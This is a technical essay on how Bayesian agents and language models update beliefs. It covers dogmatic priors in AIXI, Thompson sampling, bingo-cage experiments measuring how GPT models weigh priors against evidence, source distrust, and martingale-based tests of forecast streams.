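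Two wrong models can also be equally close to the truth, as when an agent considers only coins that land heads 30% or 70% of the time and the real coin is fair. Gelman and Shalizi cite a 1966 result by Berk that the posterior can then alternate between the two models forever. If the agent starts with even odds, seeing five more heads than tails brings it to 69 to 1 in favor of the 70% coin, and seeing five more tails than heads brings it to the same odds for the 30% coin. Over many tosses, it will repeatedly swing between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. An observer might mistake these swings for open-mindedness, although the agent can never conclude that the coin is fair.

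Comparing simulated with real data would also distinguish misspecification from a dogmatic prior. The comparison would expose the agent that settled on 90%, since it expects far too many payoffs, but would show no error in the dogmatic agent, whose predictions about option A are accurate.

### Rational players who stop experimenting

Economists found a milder version of the problem decades earlier. In 1974 Michael Rothschild studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and can learn about a price only by charging it. He showed that a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn the truth.

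For example, an agent might think option A is equally likely to pay off 80% or 20% of the time, and know that option B pays off half the time. It values a payoff one step later at 90% of a payoff now. Working backward through the possible records of successes and failures shows that its best policy is to try A until failures outnumber successes by two, then take B forever. If A actually pays off 80% of the time, the chance that the agent reaches that point and permanently abandons the better option is (0.2 ÷ 0.8)², or 1 in 16.

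When the agent stops trying A, it still gives A a 1 in 17 probability of being good. That probability never changes afterward, because B's payoffs carry no information about A. It is also well calibrated, since 1 in 17 of the options abandoned at this point are good. The agent stops because it expects another trial of A to lose more reward than the information would gain. It has made no error, and its prior contains no threat of punishment for trying A again.

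Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the question much more generally and found that an agent's beliefs converge under broad conditions, but not always on the true value. Complete learning is the best policy in some problems but not in others. Agents that plan less carefully can also get stuck. In *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control*, a decision maker always acts as though the latest estimate were exact, and with positive probability the estimates settle at a wrong value where further observations provide no information.

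Several agents can keep one another in such a position. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens, but they may be wrong about what would happen if a player acted differently. A shopkeeper who believes that any discount would start a price war never offers one, so never learns that the shop across the street would not respond.

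The shopkeeper, however, could reason about the rival's interests. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refine the concept by having players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to form beliefs about untried moves. If a price war would ruin the rival too, the shopkeeper has reason to doubt the threat without testing it. AIXI has no such reason to doubt its hell, because there is no opponent whose motives it could examine.

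### Whether such a prior is too contrived to matter

Leike and Hutter call the priors they built unnatural, and an obvious objection is that nobody would choose one. AIXI's prior depends on a programming language, because a world counts as simple if it has a short program in that language. Their construction amounts to choosing a peculiar language in which the threatening world has a short program. For an agent that only predicts, the choice of language adds at most a fixed number of errors. AIXI has no such limit, because its actions determine which data it gets.

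One could try to exclude peculiar languages by requiring short programs for translating to and from an ordinary one, but this would exclude dogmatic priors for complex policies more readily than for simple ones. With ε at 0.01, a program needs only seven extra bits to run ordinary code in the dogmatic language. In the other direction, the length of the translation program grows with the length of the description of π, and "always choose A" is very short. Leike and Hutter point out that the requirement also leaves open which language counts as ordinary.

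A stronger reply is that Bayesian agents stop exploring too soon even without a strange prior. Leike presents a theorem of Laurent Orseau's that covers every prior over the computable environments. In Orseau's example, one action earns half a point at every step, and the other leads into a long detour that earns almost nothing. If the agent kept taking the detour, it would learn to expect almost nothing from each new attempt. But it never rules out the world it is actually in, where the safe action earns half a point, so it would eventually expect more from the safe action and stop taking the detour. A second world could match the first until that point, after which the detour leads to full reward. The agent would stop taking the detour there too, so it would never discover the reward and would earn half a point less than it could at every later step. Orseau calls this the good enough effect.

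So the objection works against the extreme case, in which a prior prevents even one experiment, but not against the general problem. Training could also produce something close to the extreme case by accident. If every departure from a routine ended a training episode without further reward, a network that learned its prior from those episodes would have good reason never to depart from the routine again.

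### Exploration by Thompson sampling

One remedy keeps the Bayesian beliefs and changes how the agent acts on them. Under Thompson sampling, the agent draws one world at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that world were certainly the real one, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent keeps each draw long enough to cover nearly all of its discounted future reward. If a reward loses 10% of its value with each step of delay, 44 steps cover 99% of that total.

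With odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the threatening world, the agent draws the ordinary one about once in 100 draws. It then chooses B for the whole period, and the first payoff rules out the threatening world. The agent has about a 95% chance of discovering this within 300 draws. An agent that maximized expected reward under the same beliefs would never discover it.

Leike and colleagues prove that for every environment to which the prior gives some probability, the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value shrinks to zero:

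E[V(best policy) − V(Thompson sampling)] → 0 as time goes on

The result holds however lopsided the prior is, but it gives no time limit. Leike also shows that the agent may go on making mistakes that lose reward forever, as long as they become rarer. Exploration can also lose a lot of reward. In one of Leike's examples, a known option gives a reward of 0.99 and exactly one of 100 others gives 1, while the rest give nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that always takes the known option loses one point compared with the best choice. Thompson sampling loses about 50 because it keeps trying other options to find the one that gives 1.

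Some worlds do contain traps. If deviating from π really led to hell, the dogmatic agent would be right to keep following π, and the Thompson sampler would eventually deviate and end up there. The Thompson sampler's guarantee would still hold, because every action is optimal once none of them earns any reward. Leike therefore adds the condition that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Under that condition, and with suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss of reward per step, compared with the best policy, falls to zero.

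## ChatGPT in the bingo-cage experiments: estimating how much evidence counts

Nobody specifies a language model's prior the way theorists specify AIXI's, so an experimenter who wants to measure how much weight a model gives to evidence has to supply both the prior and the evidence. Economists developed a way to do this with human subjects, using bingo cages, and have since run the same experiments on ChatGPT.

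### Two cages and a known prior

Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether published one version in 1995. Students at four Californian universities saw two cages of six balls each. Cage A had four balls marked with the letter N, and cage B had three. The experimenters used a random device, such as a die, to pick one of the cages out of the students' sight. The students knew the odds of each cage being picked. The experimenters then drew six balls from that cage, putting each one back before the next draw, and the students said which cage they thought the balls came from.

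Suppose the device picks cage A one time in three, and four of the six balls drawn carry an N, which matches the proportion in cage A. The probability of drawing that sequence is (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)², or about 0.022, from cage A and (1/2)⁶, or about 0.016, from cage B, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.4. Since the prior odds were 1 to 2, the posterior odds are 0.7 to 1. A therefore has a probability of 0.41, and B is the better choice. If five of the six balls carried an N, the probability of A would be 0.58.

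A student who picks A after four N balls has probably judged by resemblance, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. This leads the student to give the prior too little weight, an error called base-rate neglect.

The experimenters never told the students whether their answers were right. The design therefore measures how a person combines one sample with one prior, but not how they learn from repeated successes and failures.

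### Grether's regression

In 1980 Grether proposed giving the evidence and the prior separate weights:

log posterior odds = α × log likelihood ratio + β × log prior odds

A subject who follows Bayes' rule has an α and β of 1, however strong the prior is. If α is 0, the sample has no effect. An α between 0 and 1 means conservatism, and an α above 1 means overreaction. A β below 1 means base-rate neglect, and at 0 the subject ignores the prior altogether. To estimate the two weights, an experimenter varies the prior and the sample independently and fits the equation to the subject's answers.

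A single answer could not separate a strong prior from conservatism, which means giving the evidence too little weight. Suppose two thirds of the balls in cage A and one third of those in cage B are red, and four draws all come up blue. Each blue ball halves the odds of A, so the sample should divide them by 16. Two agents each report odds of 2 to 1 in favor of A. One privately started at 32 to 1 and gave the sample its full weight. The other started at 8 to 1 and gave it half weight (α = 1/2), so it divided the odds by 4.

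The experimenter now tells both agents that a fair coin toss picks the cage. After four blue balls, the first agent gives A a probability of 1/17, or 0.06, and the second gives it 1/5, or 0.20. If the announced odds are instead 2 to 1 in favor of A, they answer 0.11 and 0.33. The first agent simply had a strong prior, and it follows Bayes' rule when given a different one. If it had ignored the coin and kept its private odds, its answers would have leaned toward A under every announced prior, and adding a constant term to the regression would detect that.

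People also weight weak and strong evidence differently, which a single α can't capture. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. People made too much of weak signals and too little of strong ones, and the switch came at signals that are right about 64% of the time. Their fitted formula gives an α of about 0.73 for a signal that is right 90% of the time and about 1.3 for one that is right 55% of the time. An experimenter could therefore conclude that the same people are conservative or that they overreact, depending on whether the signals used were all strong or all weak.

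Language models can also depart from a single α because the weight they give evidence depends on what they already believe. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an answer suggested from outside persuades a model more if the model already leans toward that answer. This means α has to be estimated separately for evidence that supports the model's prior belief and evidence that contradicts it.

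### Assigning each subject a decision rule

A group's average α can hide quite different behavior among its members, so El-Gamal and Grether tried to work out which rule each student was using. Each candidate rule sets a cutoff for each prior, and a student following the rule chooses A when the number of N balls is above the cutoff. Under Bayes' rule, the cutoff is four when A has a prior of 1/3. A student who goes by resemblance might use a cutoff of three whatever the prior.

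Their method assumes that a student follows one rule on most trials and guesses on the rest. It assigns each student the rule that makes their choices most probable. The guessing rate that fits the Californian data is 38% if everyone is assumed to follow Bayes' rule. At that rate, a choice that agrees with the student's rule has a probability of 0.81 and one that disagrees has a probability of 0.19, so a rule with three fewer disagreements than its rival makes the student's record about 77 times more probable.

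El-Gamal and Grether classified 47% of the students as Bayesian, 36% as following representativeness and 18% as conservative. When they assumed that all the students used the same rule, Bayes' rule fitted best.

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalyzed most of the same data with a two-stage model. The first stage produces a belief using Grether's regression with a constant term. The second stage turns that belief into a choice with random noise, so that mistakes are common when the belief is near one half and rare near 0 or 1. This model fitted the data much better than one with a constant rate of guessing. It put 51% of the students in a group that overweights the sample and the rest in two groups of noisy Bayesians, with no conservative group remaining. Labels inferred from choices therefore depend partly on what the analyst assumes about mistakes.

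### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o

Mu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the instructions from two of the human experiments, with a separate request for each trial. In a later experiment by El-Gamal and Grether, subjects choose a cage. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Angela Smith, subjects report the probability of cage A and are paid by a lottery in which an honest answer earns the most.

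The main score is decision efficiency, which is the probability that a subject picks the right cage divided by the probability that a perfect Bayesian would. It penalizes a mistake more the further it lowers the chance of being right. Picking cage B lowers that chance from 52% to 48% if cage A has a posterior probability of 0.52, but from 95% to 5% if A's posterior is 0.95. Simply counting how often choices agree with Bayes' rule would treat these mistakes as equally bad. For the Holt and Smith data, the researchers assumed that a subject would pick whichever cage it gave a probability above one half.

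| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a probability: efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Stating a probability: agreement with Bayes' rule | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |
| Choosing a cage: efficiency | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Choosing a cage: agreement with Bayes' rule | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |

The models also wrote out their reasoning, so the researchers could look for the source of the errors. They had another model, o3-mini, grade 500 cage-choice answers from each version and checked a subset by hand. GPT-3.5 ignored the prior in 82% of its answers but almost never ignored the sample. This is nearly the opposite of a stuck agent, since one misleading sample would overturn a well-supported belief. GPT-4 and GPT-4o almost always used both. GPT-4 still got the posterior wrong in 72% of its answers, mostly because of arithmetic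 errors, and GPT-4o got it wrong in 22%.

Base-rate neglect alone can't explain GPT-3.5's errors. If the model had only left out the prior, the probabilities it stated would still have risen consistently, on average, with the strength of the evidence. They did not, and it sometimes gave cage A a probability near 1 when the correct figure was 0.1.

GPT-4o had a different weakness in that its final choice sometimes contradicted its reasoning. In one answer it correctly calculated the probability of cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459, or 0.62, and then chose B. The automatic grader found this kind of contradiction in 4.6% of GPT-4o's answers, and a human grader found it in 14% of a sample of 50. Someone who saw only the choice of B might have inferred too low an α, even though the model had weighed the evidence correctly and then failed to compare the fraction with one half.

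These experiments give the model both the prior and the sample in the prompt, so they measure how well it combines two stated quantities. A β near 1 does not show how strongly the model holds its expectations from training.

### Good choices from beliefs that are wrong

The human subjects were 96% efficient even though many of them did not have Bayesian beliefs. In the Holt and Smith experiment, a little over half gave the prior too much weight relative to the sample, so their stated probabilities moved less than they should have. That group was 97% efficient. The noisy Bayesians, whose beliefs were erratic but right on average, were 95% efficient.

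Such choices can be optimal because, when the two cages have equal prizes, the choice depends only on whether the subject puts the probability of cage A above or below one half. Suppose a subject multiplies both the log likelihood ratio and the log prior odds by 1/4. With even prior odds, four red balls should bring the odds of cage A to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The subject arrives at 2 to 1, or 0.67, but still picks A, as a Bayesian would. The two will agree on every other sample and prior too, and the same holds for any positive multiplier applied to both terms. Noise in the choices can in principle reveal the flatter beliefs, since a subject who holds them makes more mistakes in clear cases, but Mu and colleagues warn that flat beliefs and noisy choices are hard to tell apart in practice.

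Unequal prizes reveal the difference between the Bayesian and the subject with the flattened belief. If a correct choice of A earns one point and a correct choice of B earns three, A is worth choosing only if its probability is above 3/4. The Bayesian still picks A and earns 0.94 points on average. The other subject gives B a probability of 0.33, so it expects about one point from B and switches to it, but earns only 0.18 on average. Mu and colleagues prove that only a decision maker whose beliefs match Bayes' rule exactly, and who adds no noise, chooses optimally under every set of prizes. A model that scores 99% with equal prizes could therefore do badly for a user for whom some mistakes matter more than others. This seems less likely for GPT-4o, because its stated probabilities were close to the correct ones.

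### Newer models and messier questions

Later reasoning models do better still on problems of this kind. Mu and colleagues briefly tried o1 and found it close to a perfect Bayesian. *From Prompts to Posteriors* set a harder task in 2026, using invented protein classes whose measurements follow known distributions. These distributions were randomly generated so that no model could have memorized the answers, and the researchers fixed the prior for every run. Unlike models that answered immediately, models that reasoned before answering calculated the correct posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

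Models do worse when they have to estimate the likelihoods themselves. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) showed seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements were with and without the disease, and calculated the posterior that each model's estimates implied. The models' actual posteriors were far from the implied ones. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though it drew on more information. But the models had to reply with a single letter, and the researchers read the probabilities off that letter. The result may therefore reflect how models answer without reasoning more than what Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven, can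 do when it reasons first.

Pal and colleagues also ran a test similar to the one with unequal prizes. They asked the models for the probability of events on a forecasting site, then showed them market odds and told them to bet according to their beliefs. Market odds vary from question to question, so the belief needed to justify a bet varies too. The models bet on the side favored by their stated beliefs at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often made most of their bets against those beliefs. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, found close agreement between belief and action in the most capable models they tested.

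Some models look strongly conservative. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models of up to about 15 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They compared each change in belief with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods. In the five model families they tabulate, beliefs moved only 30% to 48% as far as they should have (an α of 0.30 to 0.48). Larger models mostly had an α closer to 1. The shortfall was larger when the model assigned the evidence text a lower probability, so it may come partly from using the probability of a whole sentence as a likelihood.

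In the search tasks of *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), other models' beliefs changed most when the first data arrived, and they seem to have dropped most of their prior at that step. This finding relies on a second model that extracted beliefs from their reasoning, and on a test that doesn't require known likelihoods.

The way researchers compute a posterior can also hide the fact that a model has ignored its prior. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) ask a model repeatedly whether a hypothesis is true, before and after it sees an experiment's results, and pool both sets of answers. If the model answers yes nine times out of ten before and never afterward, the pooled estimate falls from 0.83 only to 0.45, because the formula still counts the earlier answers even though the model no longer gives the hypothesis any support.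 That suits a system built to search for surprising results, but anyone who read the 0.45 as the model's belief would wrongly conclude that the model was conservative.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models play the court in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with the evidence presented in three rounds. Without instructions on how to update, the larger models were roughly Bayesian, although the order of the evidence made some difference. The researchers then told the models to follow Grether's equation with particular weights. Large models could do this approximately, but small ones needed further training first. An α estimated from a large model's answers may therefore reflect its prompt as much as its learned parameters. If an operator tells a model to play a stubborn juror,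 the model will look conservative in a regression, and the operator can correct this by changing the prompt.

### When distrust could explain the answer

An α below 1 counts as an error only if the agent and the experimenter agree on how strong the evidence is. Suppose cage A is 80% red and cage B is 20% red. An agent starts with a 0.50 probability for cage A, then moves to 0.55 after a red ball or 0.45 after a blue one. It should have moved to 0.80 after red or 0.20 after blue, so its α is only about 0.14. But if it believes that cage A is 55% red and cage B is 45% red, it has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

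Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, review when an agent's view of the signal can explain its updates. Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv proved that some view of the signal makes the agent Bayesian whenever its prior is a weighted average of its possible posteriors, with positive weight on each. With two cages, this covers any agent that raises its belief after one color and lowers it after the other, by any amount. It includes an agent that moves in the wrong direction, since that agent may think somebody swapped the labels. The theorem also covers an agent that never moves, since it may think the draw is uninformative, so an α of 0 fits a fixed heuristic and complete distrust equally well. It does not cover an agent whose belief rises whichever ball is drawn.

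Asking the agent more questions narrows the possible explanations for its answers. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser studied what changes if the agent also forecasts its own posteriors. If an agent predicts that a red ball would move its posterior to 0.80, but reports 0.55 after seeing one, no single view of the cages can justify both numbers. An experimenter can also ask directly for the likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment with language models. Three quarters of GPT-4o's posteriors and nearly nine tenths of Claude's were 95% or higher. In almost every one of these cases, the likelihoods the models gave made the evidence infinitely strong, so posteriors that look like overreaction followed from the models' own extreme premises.

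Noor and Yang propose a more specific and therefore testable account of distrust. Their agent believes that the signal comes from the described source with probability τ and from another source otherwise, and it applies Bayes' rule to the mixture. In their example, a family member texts to ask for money. Suppose relatives ask with probability 2/3 if they need it and 1/3 if they don't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is 2 in both cases, so a reader who fully trusts the text would raise the probability of need from 0.50 to 0.67 either way. Now suppose that 1% of the texts come from scammers, who always ask. The relative's request still raises the probability to 0.66, but the acquaintance's leaves it at 0.50, because almost every such request is a scam.

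A conservative reader with an α of 1/2 would reach 0.59 in both cases, because Grether's equation uses only the ratio. An experimenter can therefore make a signal much rarer under every hypothesis while keeping the ratio fixed. If the answer changes, distrust is a better explanation than conservatism.

Bingo cages give less reason for distrust than a medical record or a news report does, because the experimenter states what the cages contain and how the balls are drawn. Mu and colleagues also checked that the models understood this, and no version misread the cages in more than 0.4% of its answers. Doubt about the balls would not explain why GPT-3.5's reasoning left out the prior. Still, people seem to keep some doubt even in controlled experiments. Noor and Yang cite one in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they were not completely sure of the information they received.

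Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, measured distrust separately. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic knew the contents of two urns and the prior. They saw one colored chip and heard about another from a participant whose reports were right 80% of the time, though the models were not told this figure. Before combining the evidence, each model had to state how reliable it thought the participant was. If 80% of an urn's chips share its color, seeing a chip should multiply the odds by 4 and hearing a report from this participant should multiply them by about 2.1, while a report that is right only half the time should leave them unchanged.

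The models often chose exactly one half, which discards the report. They did so in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the participant, in 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and in 77% when it described a Black one. Their explanations often appealed to impartiality. The separate question about reliability showed that the model had treated the source as uninformative, for a reason unrelated to the source's record. An observer who looked only at the final belief would have seen a model that ignored evidence.

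The models adjusted this distrust in response to evidence about the source. In a repeated version, the researchers scored the models' trust and revealed after each of twelve rounds whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, four of five model configurations trusted Black and white participants with identical records almost equally. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate instead roughly doubled the rate at which they discarded reports.

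Models can also trust a source too much. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models answered four-option questions after reading a predictor's choice and its stated accuracy. A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, and a model should move away from the choice of one that is never right. Both models moved substantially toward the predictor's choice in both cases. They might have disbelieved the stated accuracy, as Noor and Yang's agent would. But both also moved further toward a predictor with a stated accuracy of 1% than toward one with 5%, and it is hard to think of a reasonable doubt about the stated accuracy that would explain this.

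## Forecast streams: testing whether belief changes are predictable

The bingo-cage experiments work because the experimenter knows how strong the evidence is. With real events, nobody knows exactly how far a news report should move a forecast. A statistician can still test a forecaster using its forecast stream, the series of probabilities it gives for one event over time.

The tests rely on the martingale property: a Bayesian's belief changes cannot be predicted from the beliefs it already holds. If π is its current probability and π′ is its next one, then

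E[π′ | all beliefs so far] = π

The earlier agent gives option A a 0.9 probability of being good, where a good option pays off 80% of the time and a bad one 20%. It expects a payoff with probability 0.74, which would raise its belief to 0.973, and a failure with probability 0.26, which would lower it to 0.692. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is 0.90, the same as its current belief. If the agent expected its belief to rise on average, it would already have reason to raise it.

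### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test that needs no information about the evidence. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. They define uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when the forecast is one half and 0 when it is certain. For a single step, a little algebra gives

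movement − fall in uncertainty = (π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The forecaster knows π before the news arrives, so the first factor is fixed. The second factor averages zero by the martingale property. A Bayesian's expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in its uncertainty. This holds however informative the news is, and Augenblick and colleagues point out that it also holds for any part of a stream.

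Suppose someone forecasts the chance that two fair coins, flipped one after the other, will both land heads. The forecast starts at 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the forecast rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 1 or 0, so the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

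A forecaster's beliefs move too much for the certainty gained if the forecaster overreacts to news or forgets part of the prior, and too little if the forecaster underreacts. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who saw 20 signals, each right 75% of the time, and then learned the outcome. Those who gave each signal 0.75 times its proper weight had a ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction of 0.73, and those who gave it 1.25 times its proper weight had a ratio of 1.27. In this setting the ratio is almost the same as the weight on the evidence in Grether's regression. But the ratio alone does not identify the error, because a forecaster who weighs the signals correctly and gives the prior 0.95 times its proper weight also has a ratio above 1 (1.14).

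The test also detects a fault that calibration misses. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. A forecaster that bases each forecast only on the latest signal can be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts keep jumping around without becoming more certain, so their movement is far too large.

### Volunteers, baseball and betting markets

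Augenblick and Rabin first applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Random reporting error could explain this only if its standard deviation were about 0.13 around a belief of one half, which is implausibly large. The excess was also a stable trait. Among volunteers who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with that in the second half.

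The website Fangraphs estimates each baseball team's chance of winning after every play by looking up how often teams in similar situations won in the past. Over 11,753 games, its forecasts moved 7% too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the game may have changed since the seasons the algorithm draws on, or that the algorithm uses information and later drops it. For example, if teams leading 2–0 always won and teams leading 2–1 won three quarters of the time, the forecast would fall from 100% to 75% when the other side scored, even though a team that had led 2–0 was still certain to win. An algorithm that consistently ignored a fact, such as which team is at home, would still pass the test.

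Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closest to balance. Over roughly 286,000 sports events, movement was 4.6% too large, and removing very small trades reduced the excess to 1.2%.

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, derived the same expected total by another route and tested two models of professional basketball. The cruder model used the current lead but not the time remaining, so a five-point lead counted as much in the first quarter as ten seconds from the end. Its forecasts were far too volatile. Including the time remaining made them less volatile, but still too volatile. Foster and Stine then corrected the forecasts using only the forecasts themselves. In a season of 1,161 games reserved for testing, average movement fell to about the expected 0.25, and accuracy improved slightly.

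### Early language models and invented coin tosses

Researchers have applied the martingale property to language models in two different ways. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 a record of 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them generate more. Because a model makes up the new tosses, they carry no information about the coin, so its average prediction should be the same for the last invented toss as for the first.

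Most models passed when they generated 25 coin tosses, though GPT-4 often did not. More models drifted when they generated 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but one of the models clearly failed, even on short runs. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models' learning from context was not Bayesian. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the models continued a list without reasoning, unlike the newer models that calculated exact posteriors in *From Prompts to Posteriors*.

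A model that always gave heads a probability of one half, whatever tosses it had seen, would satisfy both equalities that Falck and colleagues checked. It would generate independent fair tosses, and its predictions would never drift.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at how beliefs change while a model reasons. They fitted the equation

change in belief = M × prior belief + constant + error

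across many questions. The slope M is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be zero. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

The experiments covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from forecasting sites, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and from decisions about which papers a machine-learning conference should accept. Each model was tested under three conditions: no special instructions, a prompt to think critically, and a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. These combinations gave 54 settings in which a model reasoned step by step on its own. The score was positive in 51 of them, and significantly so in 48.

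The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. At 0.103, if a model gives one claim a probability 0.5 higher than another, the next change in the first claim's probability will on average be about 0.05 higher than the next change in the second's, and this can add up over a long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 was less prone to entrenchment than the other models. The prompt to think critically made almost no difference overall.

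When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. The three negative scores outside debate are harder to explain because they all came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to argue only for its existing belief, where one would expect the most entrenchment. This casts some doubt on whether the score measures only stubbornness.

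The Martingale Score, M, is closely related to the movement test. When belief changes average zero, excess movement per step equals −2 × M × the variance of the prior beliefs. A positive score therefore means that beliefs moved too little, as in underreaction. The human volunteers made the opposite error and moved their beliefs too much.

He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 gets 0.25. In the forecasting settings, the Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 when the Martingale Score was near zero, and worse than 0.25 when the Martingale Score was 0.04. They did not establish the same link for paper reviews, where they regard the conference's decisions as a noisy standard.

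### Whose belief the score measures

The beliefs in this study are probabilities that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, assigned after each step of a model's reasoning. The instructions asked for GPT-4o's own assessment as an independent observer, so some of the measured entrenchment may be GPT-4o's rather than that of the model it was reading. GPT-4o also received the whole chain of reasoning at once and had to score each step as though it had read no further. Other judge models agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78, as did two people on about 20 problems each. This agreement shows that readers draw similar conclusions from the text, but not that the model that wrote it held those beliefs.

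Random errors by the judge cannot explain the positive scores, because they pull the slope down. If the judge accidentally overstates a prior belief, the next change will look too small or even negative. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions and the judge's independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors alone would produce a slope of about −0.04, enough to hide the average effect in forecasting. In the movement test, the same kind of error adds twice its variance to the excess movement at each step, so noise makes a forecaster look as if it overreacts in both tests. However, a judge that systematically grows more confident as one-sided text piles up would create a positive score by itself.

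A positive score could also arise if a model's first estimates are too close to one half and its reasoning then sensibly moves them toward 0 or 1. The changes would be predictable, but the error would be in the first estimates. In forecasting, the link with worse Brier scores is evidence against this explanation, since such changes should improve accuracy. But that link comes from comparing whole settings that differ in model and prompt, so it is weak evidence about any particular chain of reasoning.

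A more basic limit, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models received no new outside evidence as they reasoned. A model that becomes more confident in a view as it reasons might still drop that view after reading a single news report.

### Why an agent that never updates passes

A forecaster that forecasts 0.9 every day, whatever happens, satisfies the martingale property. Its next forecast is predictable, but the property rules out only predictable rises and falls. Its movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero. Its Martingale Score is also zero, provided that its fixed forecasts differ from question to question so that there is a slope to fit. Augenblick and Rabin's significance test gives no grounds for rejecting the forecaster either, because the test divides by the spread of the results, which is zero here. They note that the test does not apply to a belief that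 stays constant.

More data of the same kind will not help, because the tests don't use the evidence the agent received. Augenblick and Rabin explain that someone who ignores a signal has the same beliefs as a Bayesian who never received it. They see this as an advantage in some settings, since a reasonable person can miss a piece of news. But it also means that an agent that ignores all evidence, the clearest case of a stuck agent, passes the tests perfectly.

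An agent whose forecasts barely move is nearly as hard to detect. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe in the next 100 days, and they have a 50% chance of avoiding one. Each day without a gaffe raises a Bayesian's forecast slightly. If no gaffe happens, the forecast rises from 0.5 to 1 with a total movement of only about 0.0026, roughly a hundredth of the expected 0.25. A Bayesian would have a total this small half the time, so it is no reason to suspect the forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single stream of very small movements can rule out Bayesian updating.

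A single stream can in principle show too much movement, since a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07. But even erratic forecasts rarely move that much. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports an agent's forecasts of whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by a certain date. The agent started at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after its first search suggested that such renamings usually fail. It jumped to 0.65 when it found the presidential order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 0.65 for seven more steps, then submitted 0.28. The website did not show the name by the deadline.

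Including the final drop to 0, the total movement is 0.78, three times the expected amount. By the simplest bound, a Bayesian could reach that total in up to 32% of streams, so this stream alone doesn't prove the agent isn't Bayesian. The seven steps at 0.65 add nothing to the total, and they would look the same whether the agent read each result and found it uninformative or ignored them all.

### What the outcome adds

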